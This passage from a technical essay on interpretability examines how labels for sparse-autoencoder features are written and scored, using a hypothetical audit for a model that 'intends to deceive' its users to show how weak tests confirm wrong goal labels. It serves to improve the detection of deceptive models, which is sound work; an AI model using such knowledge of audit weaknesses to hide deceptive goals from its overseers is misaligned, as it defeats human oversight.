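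Jiang and colleagues, who used labelled features to compare collections of text, give their labelling model ten texts that activate a feature and ten that don't. They ask it to find the most specific property that only the first group has, and to try to give a single unified property rather than a list. This works well for a feature with one meaning, but for a polysemantic feature it encourages the model to invent a connection between unrelated examples. The required answer also has no field for saying that the pattern is unclear.

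Other prompts make it easier to report doubt. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tell their labelling model to look for literal patterns first and to answer "No concept found" if nothing clear recurs. The prompt from *SAGE* (2025), a system in which a language model tests its own ideas about a feature, requires an explanation, an alternative explanation and a suggestion about what might not activate the feature. At least one hypothesis must be a negative control, which predicts that some input will leave the feature inactive. For the "secretly" feature, the explanations could include "the word 'secretly'" and "text about deception", and the model could then be tested on a deceptive sentence without the word.

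Sometimes the prompt names the answer the researchers are looking for. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) uses one language model to label features and another to rate how closely each label relates to a particular type of reasoning, such as calculation or fact retrieval. The second model's prompt includes the type's name, a description, keywords and typical signs. A feature counts as related if its label scores at least 0.5. This is a sensible way to sort many labels, and the first model's prompt leaves out the hypothesis. But "related to" is a loose standard, and nearly any feature that is active on numbers could count as related to calculation. The "secretly" feature would probably pass if the type were "deception".

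*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that instructions to a labelling model may bias or limit the labels. It avoids this problem by describing each feature in an image generator with a list of the objects present when the feature is active. A list of objects can't express an intention, so this method should rarely label a feature as a goal by mistake, but it also couldn't produce a correct goal label. Someone still has to decide which objects the list may include.

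Studies of prompt design have mostly examined other choices. Choi, Huang and colleagues (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024) and Puri, Jain and colleagues (*FADE*, 2025) tested how the quality of descriptions depends on the number of examples and on how the prompt displays each token's activity. Choi and colleagues also trained a model to write descriptions. Puri and colleagues found that SAE features can respond to patterns so specific that the labelling model misses the trigger or describes it too vaguely to be useful. Both problems could allow expectation to influence the label, since a labeller who can't find the real trigger may fall back on a familiar concept.

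### When two labelers agree

Researchers often check labels by asking a second person or model to label the same features. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each assigned categories to features at random but used each category as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

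In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE features into categories and agreed 84.2% of the time (kappa = 0.79), which implies chance agreement of about 25%. They worked independently, but both could see the categories GPT-4o had suggested. If both tended to accept the suggestion when the evidence was unclear, they would agree more often even if neither had found better evidence. It is unclear from the agreement rate how often this happened, and the rate would have been more informative if one expert had worked without the suggestions.

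Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, compared features in two language models with recordings of human brain activity. To separate features about meaning from those about grammar or word form, they had GPT-4 assign each feature to one of five categories (semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other) based on its 20 top-activating tokens with a few words of context. To test whether the labels depended on GPT-4, they had Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company, relabel 200 features using the same prompt.

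The two models agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 overall and 0.87 for semantic features. Agreement was weakest for the "other" category, at 0.68. This is good evidence that the labels did not depend on the quirks of one model. But both models saw the same tokens and received the same prompt, which instructed them to act as a "neurolinguistic annotator" and choose exactly one of five categories. If the examples or categories favoured a wrong answer, they would have pushed both models towards it.

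Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks test whether the categories are reproducible but can't rule out a blind spot that the labelling model shares with the model it labels. They also tested how much labelling errors would affect their conclusions by randomly changing up to 20% of the labels. The main results held, although the variance in brain activity that only semantic features explained fell from 0.048 to 0.035. However, random changes don't reproduce the effect of a shared expectation, which would move the doubtful labels in the same direction.

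Two graduate students also categorised 500 of the features. Guo and colleagues report 14% disagreement between people and GPT-4, but their detailed comparison suggests a higher figure. The students confirmed 62% to 86% of GPT-4's labels, depending on the category, which averages to about 21% disagreement. The students' labels are a useful addition to the comparison between models because people can have different prior beliefs.

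Kappa can be high even when most goal labels are wrong. Suppose that a goal label is correct for 20 of 200 features, and that two labelers both expect to find goals. Each labels 60 features as goals, with 55 in common. They agree on 190 features, or 95%, and chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. Kappa is then 0.88, higher than in Guo and colleagues' audit, although at least 40 of each labeler's 60 goal labels are wrong.

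### An experiment that would change only the hypothesis

To measure how expectation affects feature labels, researchers would need to hold the features and examples fixed and change only what the labeler is told to expect. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which separately varied the text corpus, the sample of examples, the labeling model and the wording of finished explanations to see how explanation scores changed, but did not vary what the labeler was told to expect.

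In a simple, inexpensive experiment, researchers would choose a set of features, fix the examples for each one, and randomly assign each feature to a neutral prompt or to a prompt that names a suspected goal. The two prompts would be identical except for a sentence such as "We suspect that this model is trying to deceive its users." A reader who doesn't know which prompt produced which label would then decide whether each label describes a goal, using a definition fixed in advance that includes "intention to deceive the user" but not "deception" alone.

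The number of features needed depends on the size of the effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of goal labels under the two prompts and p̄ is their average, the number per group for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

An experiment with 80% power would detect a real effect of the assumed size four times out of five. If the neutral prompt produced goal labels for 10% of features and the other prompt for 25%, the experiment would need about 100 features per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would require nearly 700 per group.

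The choice of features matters as much as their number. Expectation should have little effect on a feature that is active only on the Golden Gate Bridge. If one feature in five is ambiguous, and naming a goal changes the label for half of those, the share of features labeled as goals rises by only ten percentage points, from 10% to 20%. Detecting that rise would take about 200 features per group. Researchers could instead select ambiguous features in advance, such as those that independent labelers have already labeled differently. This would make the effect easier to detect, but the result would apply only to such features, not to a whole catalogue.

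Mistakes by the blind reader would also make the effect look smaller. Suppose the reader recognises 90% of the true goal labels and mistakes 5% of the others for goal labels. Rates of 10% and 25% would then appear as 13.5% and 26.3%, and the experiment would need about 150 features per group instead of 100.

A language model allows a more efficient design because it can label the same feature under both prompts in separate sessions, without remembering the first label. Only features whose classification changes provide evidence about the effect. If 17% of features gained a goal label when the prompt named a goal and 2% lost one, about 64 features would be enough. Repeating the prompts many times would make the result for each feature more precise, but it would not replace testing more features. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise based their uncertainty on 20 texts rather than on 185,271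 valid responses.

People would remember the first prompt, so each person should receive only one. Their labels would also be less independent, because someone who reads goals into one feature is likely to do so with others. If each person labelled ten features and the correlation between labels from the same person was 0.1, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 190 features and 19 people per group. Rosenthal and Fode had six students per group, which is one reason to be cautious about the exact size of their effect.

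A rise in goal labels would show that the hypothesis affects the label, but not that the labeler made a mistake, because a well-founded suspicion is a good reason to prefer one of several labels that fit. Additional prompts could help distinguish reasonable use of the hypothesis from the effect of suggestion.

| Sentence added to the neutral prompt | What a change in the labels would suggest |
|---|---|
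| "We suspect that this model is trying to deceive its users." | The hypothesis affects the labels, rightly or wrongly |
| "We suspect that this feature responds to particular words." | Labels move towards any plausible suggestion, not only towards goals |
| "We chose this hypothesis at random: the model is trying to deceive its users." | The labeler fails to ignore a suggestion that carries no information |

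The third prompt is the strictest test because a labeler has no good reason to change a label because of a hypothesis it has been told was drawn at random. Kapetanovic and colleagues' judges were not told that the scores were random, so they could reasonably have taken them for real evaluations.

Researchers could also include features whose correct label is known. They could make some by collecting sentences that contain "secretly" and marking that word as though a feature had responded to it. A goal label for such a set would be wrong regardless of the prompt. The set should include sentences about surprise parties as well as lies, so that a careful labeler could find the right answer. If suspicion of deception still led labelers to choose goal labels, they would be ignoring evidence, not just using the hypothesis to settle an open question.

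The experiment should include several labelling models. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, the same information lowered one model's average score by 0.71 and another's by 0.01, so a result from a single model would be weak evidence about the labels other models write.

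## What scores of automated explanations measure

Few catalogues of features have a second labeler. Researchers usually check labels with an explanation score instead, which measures how well a language model judge can predict from the label where the feature is active. How much a high score confirms a goal label depends on which texts the judge receives and what it has to predict about them. The score can look like independent confirmation because the recorded activity doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

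### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring. The judge reads a label and an excerpt and predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions pᵢ and the true activities aᵢ:

r = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)²]

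Here p̄ and ā are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activity, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature is active on words of secrecy. In the sentence "She secretly kept the letter in a hidden drawer", its activity is 8 on "secretly", 6 on "hidden" and 0 on the other seven words. A judge given the label "words of secrecy" might predict 10 for both words, which gives a correlation of 0.99 with the actual activity. A judge given the label "intends to deceive" might predict 10 for "secretly" and 5 each for "kept" and "hidden". The correlation is still 0.87, because the words that activate the feature also make a reader suspect deception.

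Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a label should work as a classifier that separates text where a feature is active from text where it is not. They consider this distinction more important than the exact strength of the activity because an SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. They propose several scores based on this distinction, and detection and fuzzing are the closest of these to simulation.

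In detection, the judge reads whole excerpts and decides which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI's original version used 50 excerpts, five from each tenth of the feature's activity distribution, plus 20 random excerpts on which the feature was inactive. In fuzzing, every excerpt activates the feature, but some have the active words marked and others have randomly chosen words marked. The judge decides which excerpts are marked correctly.

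Both tests produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of positive examples accepted + share of negative examples rejected) / 2

Averaging the shares of positive and negative examples that a judge labels correctly prevents it from scoring well by giving the same answer every time. If the judge also rates its confidence that each example is positive, researchers can calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. For both measures, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

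Detection and fuzzing can expose different mistakes. Suppose the feature is active on "secretly" only in court reports. The label "the word 'secretly'" would score well in fuzzing, where the judge only has to recognise the right word. It would score lower in detection if the inactive excerpts included novels that contain the word. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores, so the scores are related but not interchangeable. On inspection, the judge in fuzzing largely failed to recognise the wrongly marked excerpts, even though the marks were in random places.

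None of these scores takes into account what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues therefore also propose an intervention score:

S = E[log p(label | steered text)] − E[log p(label | ordinary text)]

To compute an intervention score, a judge reads text that the model wrote while researchers steered the feature, and text it wrote without steering. The score is high if the steered text makes the label seem more probable. Very strong steering can make a model repeat a few words, which is easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. One feature they studied makes a model produce words associated with reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6 because the inputs that activate it have no simple description. An intervention score is closer to the evidence needed to label a feature as a goal,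 but a feature can make a model write about reputation without making it seek a reputation.

### How a wrong label can score 0.93

Suppose a researcher gives the secrecy feature the label "intends to deceive" and tests the label by detection. The judge accepts 45 of 50 excerpts on which the feature is active, because most of them describe people hiding something. It rejects 48 of 50 random excerpts on which the feature is inactive. The balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.93.

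The researcher then replaces the random excerpts with hard negatives, in this case plainly worded lies such as a thief telling the police, "I was at home all evening." The feature is inactive on all 50 because they contain no words of secrecy, but the judge accepts 40 of them because they fit the label. The balanced accuracy falls to (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55, just above chance.

The rival label "words of secrecy" might produce the results in the second row.

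| Label | Active excerpts accepted | Random inactive excerpts accepted | Balanced accuracy | Plain lies accepted | Balanced accuracy with plain lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "intends to deceive" | 45 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.93 | 40 of 50 | 0.55 |
| "words of secrecy" | 47 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.96 | 2 of 50 | 0.95 |

The right label scores 0.40 higher than the other when the negatives are plain lies, but only 0.03 higher when they are random excerpts, and with so few excerpts that smaller gap could easily be chance. Random excerpts are mostly about things like football or cooking, so either label is enough to reject them.

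Even the 0.93 overstates how well the judge would pick out active excerpts in ordinary text, because half the excerpts in the test activate the feature. Suppose the feature is active in one excerpt in 10,000, and the researcher runs the same judge on a million excerpts of ordinary text. It would accept 90 of the 100 active excerpts, but also 4% of the others, or about 40,000, so only about 0.2% of the excerpts it accepted would activate the feature.

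The source of the active excerpts also affects the score. In text that the researcher collected because it was about deception, nearly every "secretly" would describe a liar's actions. A general collection would include excerpts about surprise parties and secret recipes, and the judge might reject many of them as examples of an intention to deceive. The score of 0.93 therefore depends partly on the collection, as the labels of BERT's neurons did.

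### Tests of labels that had scored well

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) investigated how often real labels have this problem. They used labels that Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Only about 1,700 of these labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues tested 300 of those, chosen at random.

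They interpreted each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the label and on no other text. To find text that fit the label but didn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each in a sentence. To find the opposite error, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

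On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their labels (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons averaged 0.00, so the labels contain some information about the neurons. But they often covered text that didn't activate the neuron and left out text that did. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another.

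The simulation score also did not distinguish better labels from worse ones among the 300. Its correlation with the F1 score was −0.1. All 300 labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, which weakens this evidence because a narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. The simulation score used ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can lower the label's score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score although half of what it predicts is false. The label "intends to deceive" benefits in the same way, because few random excerpts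 contain a plain lie that could show the label is wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. They chose groups of neurons by their labels and compared them with neurons chosen at random and with neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set the neurons in a group to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from those neurons, it should answer 2001.

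On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Labels about numbers did better, but still much worse than choosing neurons directly by their activity. The failure can't be due to a lack of influential neurons, because in the first layer, the 20% whose activity followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. But single neurons are a difficult case because they are often polysemantic and act together with other neurons. Labels for SAE features might do better on the same test.

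Some labels were too vague to test without first deciding what they meant. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to". Given the label "related to deception", one judge might accept any story about spies and another only lies, so the score depends partly on how the judge interprets the label.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short summary of the original research, acknowledges that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation. It also notes that the method does not explain how a neuron affects later processing. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops could be helping the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

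### Harder negatives for SAE features

Label tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that SAE features have part of the same problem. A Qwen model and a Mistral model judged each other's labels for 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models. For Qwen's labels, the average AUROC fell from 0.79 when the inactive excerpts were random to 0.68 when a similar feature was active on them. For Mistral's labels, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Overall, the labels lost about a third of their advantage over chance.

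A lower score on a harder test does not prove that the labels are wrong, since judges may make more mistakes with closely related text. But the researchers chose these excerpts for similarities between features, not for how well they fitted the label. Counterexamples designed for a particular label, like the plain lies, could lower its score much further.

In the same tests, the researchers also scored labels for the 100 features in each model whose removal did the most damage to its predictions. In five of the eight models, the AUROC for these features with random negatives was only 0.47 to 0.57 when Qwen wrote the labels, and 0.59 to 0.67 when Mistral did. The cause was mainly technical. Many of these features worked together to rebuild one very strong direction in the model's activity, and the scores rose when the researchers handled that direction separately. Still, someone searching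 for goals is likely to pick features with large effects, and a good average score for randomly chosen features is weak evidence that the labels on those features are accurate.

### Labels that fit many features

A label may describe a feature correctly and also fit many others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* reports that experts who labelled 722 features by hand used only 235 different labels, and that 593 of the features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features in 18 parts of two models.

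The amount of information in the labels shows how much ambiguity remains. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If nₐ features have the label a, the information that a label provides is on average

I = log₂ 722 − Σ (nₐ / 722) log₂ nₐ

where the sum runs over the 235 labels. The result is 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features. Someone who knows a feature's label therefore still has, on average, about seven candidates for which feature it is.

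Two features with the same label that are active on the same test excerpts get the same detection score, even if they have different roles in the model. Suppose an audit finds 40 features labeled "deception", each with a score of 0.9. The scores don't show whether any of the 40 is involved when the model itself deceives someone, or whether they all respond to stories about fraud.

One proposed remedy is a discrimination score. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the judge compares text that activates only f with text that activates only g. The score is the share of pairs in which it rates the first text as the better fit for f's label, so a label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. Another proposal, which takes less computation, divides the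 detection score by the number of features with the same label. This seems to penalize shared labels too heavily, since "plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score even if it perfectly described all 101 features with that label.

Features can correctly share a label, since a model may need information about plurals at several layers. The figure of 82.1% may also be unusually high, because most of the common labels concern singular and plural words, so the experts had evidently labelled many features with closely related functions. The analysis did not include labels written by language models or any new scoring, so the claim that automated labels overlap at least as much is still a prediction.

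### Similar scores for untrained networks

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so there is no reason to attribute goals to it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such models to test what explanation scores show about learning. They trained their SAEs normally on these models. The later *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead restricted parts of the SAEs to random values.

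The researchers used the Pythia family of language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One random version had the parameters from before training. In two others, the researchers replaced trained parameters with random values that had the same average and spread, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they gave the trained model new random numbers for every token, so the same token had different numbers each time it appeared.

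For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features and judged the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that the features come from anything the model learned.

The labels for the random networks may still be correct. Even a random network passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on the word "secret". The label "the word 'secret'" would then be accurate, and its high score justified, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that training had given the model a concept of secrecy.

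Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activity, in its top-activating examples, that falls on token t. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is divided equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that many features responded to only one or a few tokens. But entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. The control had consistently high entropy because its features had no stable relationship to words.

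The scores do not overlap in every model. In small models such as Pythia-70m, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Earlier research on a single-layer model also found that scores could distinguish trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues studied only one family of models and used one model to write the labels. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and they describe the usual measures as "useful but insufficient proxies".

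Researchers could adapt this method as a control when they search a model for goals. They would run the same search on a random version of the model and count the high-scoring labels that mention deception. If they found about as many as in the trained model, those labels would probably reflect words in the test text and not something the model had learned to do.

### How far scores change when researchers repeat the test

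A score is of little use for choosing features if it would have been very different with another set of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this by changing one part of the scoring procedure at a time. They used up to about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

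Here σ²_between is the variance due to stable differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance in the same feature's scores when the procedure changes. If σ²_between is 0.01 and σ²_within is 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, so only a quarter of the variance comes from stable differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues consider values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

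| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

*The first value in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.*

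A feature's score may change between corpora for a real reason, since some features respond to a pattern in only one kind of text. But a new random draw from the same corpus should make little difference. For simulation scores, the intraclass correlation across draws was about zero, so a feature's score on one draw was almost no help in predicting how it would compare with other features on the next. In Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%.

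A low ICC can also occur because the features are similar in quality, which leaves few stable differences to measure. A low ICC would be less worrying for someone who wants only an average, and the averages were fairly stable. For example, the average detection score for Pythia-160M was between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora. But searches for goals depend on the scores of particular features.

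Suppose someone picks a feature because its detection score is 0.90 on one draw, when the average for all features is 0.67. The ICC for detection in Pythia-160M is 0.18, so the best estimate of the feature's score on another draw is 0.67 + 0.18 × (0.90 − 0.67), or about 0.71. Most of its apparent advantage was probably luck. Van der Ben and colleagues found the same problem when they compared the ten or twenty highest-scoring features from different draws. For simulation and detection, the lists overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less.

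Paraphrasing a label while keeping the test examples the same hardly changed its simulation and detection scores, so these scores seem to depend on what the label means. Fuzzing scores changed a great deal, which is a good reason not to rely on fuzzing alone. Comparing the labels would not have revealed this instability, because labels from different conditions remained similar even when their scores differed.

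These figures come from one judge, Gemini Flash, and one layer in each model, so other settings might give more stable scores. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting the ICC. They also note that they studied reliability, not validity. A label can score the same every time and still be wrong, as "intends to deceive" probably would if every test used random negatives.

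### What a high score supports

In a detection test, a judge given the label "intends to deceive" looks for text in which somebody intends to deceive. It would accept nearly the same excerpts if the label were "text about deceiving people" or "the model's goal of deceiving people", so all three labels would get almost the same score, even though they mean very different things about the model. The likelihood ratio between the topic label and the goal label is therefore close to 1, and by Bayes' rule a high score barely changes the odds between them.

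Hard negatives help with an earlier problem but not with this one. If the feature had also been active on the plain lies, the result would have favoured deception over words of secrecy. But a feature that detects lies well would produce the same result, so this would not have shown that the model wants to deceive anyone.

Researchers can make part of a goal label testable by stating when the feature should be active. The label "active when the model is about to deceive its user" predicts activity before the model's own lies and no activity on novels about liars. If the test includes both kinds of text, the label will score low if the feature responds only to the topic of lying. A high score would then be good evidence that the feature is active before the model lies. The score doesn't measure whether the feature contributes to the lie, or whether the model would deceive in another way if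 the feature were blocked. Testing those requires intervening on the feature and observing the model's behaviour.

The best argument for explanation scores is that they make it practical to remove bad labels from very large catalogues. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that judging five excerpts for each of a million features would cost about $125 by detection or fuzzing with a small commercial model, and $4,700 by simulation. It recommended using the cheaper methods to find relevant features and more expensive ones to investigate them. Van der Ben and colleagues also want to keep the scores, because tests that intervene on features do not yet scale to millions of features.

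A low score is often more useful than a high one. If a judge can't use a label to tell text that activates the feature from random text, the label is a poor guide to when the feature is active. But discarding every feature with a low score would also remove features like the one for reputation, whose effects on the output are clearer than the inputs that activate them. A feature that helps a model pursue a goal could plausibly be like this. Scores also vary across random draws, which is another reason not to discard a feature because of a single low score.

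A filter raises the share of labels that are right only if wrong labels fail it more often than right ones. Suppose half of 16,000 labels are right, and the filter passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 7,200 right labels and 2,400 wrong ones, so the share that is right rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that 60 of the labels are goal labels and only 20 of those are right. If the wrong ones name the topic correctly and are mistaken only about the goal, they will pass as often as the right ones. The filter then keeps 18 right goal labels and 36 wrong ones, so only a third are right, the same as before filtering.

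## Adversarial relabelling: attempts to break a label

Random excerpts rarely include a text that would show a label is wrong, so a researcher who doubts a goal label has to find or write one. In adversarial relabelling, one person or model proposes a label, and another tries to refute it by building counterexamples or defending a rival label.

### The procedure, applied to the CoinRun feature

The procedure has five steps:

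1. State the label as a prediction about when the feature is active.
2. Write the strongest rival label.
3. Build inputs on which the two labels disagree.
4. Measure the feature on those inputs.
5. Keep the label, narrow it or drop it.

Suppose a researcher has given the label "coin" to the feature that is active near the coin at the end of a CoinRun level. The researcher could test this label by predicting that the feature will reach at least half its recorded maximum whenever a coin is on screen, and stay below a twentieth of it when there is none. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the researcher should fix them before measuring anything. Otherwise, the researcher could count a middling response to a moved coin as evidence for whichever label they prefer.

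A strong rival label fits all the examples that led to the original label. "Lava" would be easy to refute, and refuting it would add little support for "coin". "End wall" is much harder to rule out, because every top-activating example shows a coin beside a wall. To test it against "coin", the researcher needs levels with a coin far from the wall and levels with a wall but no coin.

| Coin, no wall nearby | Wall, no coin | What to do with the label "coin" |
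|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | Keep it |
| Inactive | Inactive | Narrow it to "coin beside an end wall" |
| Active | Active | Replace it with "coin or end wall" |
| Inactive | Active | Drop it |

The last result would not establish the label "end wall". In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the critic's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, with or without a coin, so the label "reward is near" would fit the result equally well. To separate the two labels, the researcher would need a place where the estimate is high but there is no wall.

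The procedure can also miss a rival label that nobody thinks of. The "coin" feature that Hilton and colleagues found was also active on the white square that shows the agent running right at full speed. A researcher who varied only coins and walls could overlook this. Comparing levels that differ in only one respect helps, for example the same frame with the agent running and standing still.

Labelling a feature "the agent's goal" implies a prediction about behaviour, so the label must be tested by moving the coin, as Langosco and colleagues did. It can fail that test even if the label "coin" has passed every other one.

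In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent that labels features in language models. The agent is itself a language model, with tools for testing its own labels. It can write texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, matched pairs that differ only in the suspected cause, and texts designed to break its current label. In one case, it used sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature. The word was not enough, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

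Researchers can also look for counterexamples in existing text. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used similarity to find hard negatives. They also divided each explanation into components and refined it repeatedly with a tree-based method. They report that both changes improved the explanations, and that the hard negatives exposed biases in existing methods. Components are useful for a polysemantic feature because a counterexample may refute only one part of its label. With "coin or end wall", for instance, the researcher could drop "end wall" and keep "coin".

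### Candidate features for reasoning

Ma and colleagues made the most extensive attempt to break a label in their 2026 study of "reasoning" features. Their theorem about sparse coding suggested that an SAE may keep a recurring cue word and lose most of the behaviour that accompanies it. They wanted to know whether this had happened to features that researchers would naturally label "reasoning".

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not respond to other text just because it contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore". It must also stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic. They call this definition intentionally strict.

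To find candidates, they compared 1,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 pieces of general text, each cut to at most 64 tokens. They took a feature's highest activity on any token as its activity on the whole text, and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, so a d of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. Ma and colleagues did this in 22 configurations, covering six language models, several layers and two collections of reasoning text. In two of them, they used another measure instead of Cohen's d. They kept the top 100 features each time, except in one configuration that yielded only 78.

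The candidates did well on the first condition, with an average d between 0.60 and 1.04. But the lists from the two collections of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 candidates for the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model. A feature for reasoning in general should usually have appeared on both lists.

### Inserting the cue words

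To test the second condition, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active, and inserted them into text without reasoning. The simplest method put three of these tokens in front of a passage. Others scattered the tokens through the text, replaced words with them, or inserted phrases of two or three tokens. Each test used 500 passages with insertions and 500 without. The researchers classified each feature by whichever of the eight methods had the largest effect.

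| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 26% |

*Shares of the 1,400 candidates in the 14 main configurations. Some features count twice because they were candidates for both collections.*

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of the candidates activated after a few tokens were inserted. That range applies to the 14 main configurations. Across all 22, it is 43% to 96%.

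"Activated" overstates the smaller effects. If the activity were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random passage with inserted tokens had a 56% chance of activating the feature more than a random passage without them, compared with 71% for a d of 0.8. Still, the small effects are unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 passages in each group, a feature that the insertions did not affect would reach a d of 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time.

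The size of the response also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. In one configuration, the insertions raised the candidates' mean activity from 417 to 550, close to the mean of 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. The inserted tokens therefore seem to reproduce the strongest responses better than the typical one.

Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages with untouched ones. Inserting three unrelated words in the same positions would have shown how much of the rise came from interrupting the text. The results also differed a good deal between models, so the average across the main configurations doesn't apply to every model. In the two Gemma 2 models, the insertions had a large effect on no more than 8% of the candidates.

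### Counterexamples written by a model

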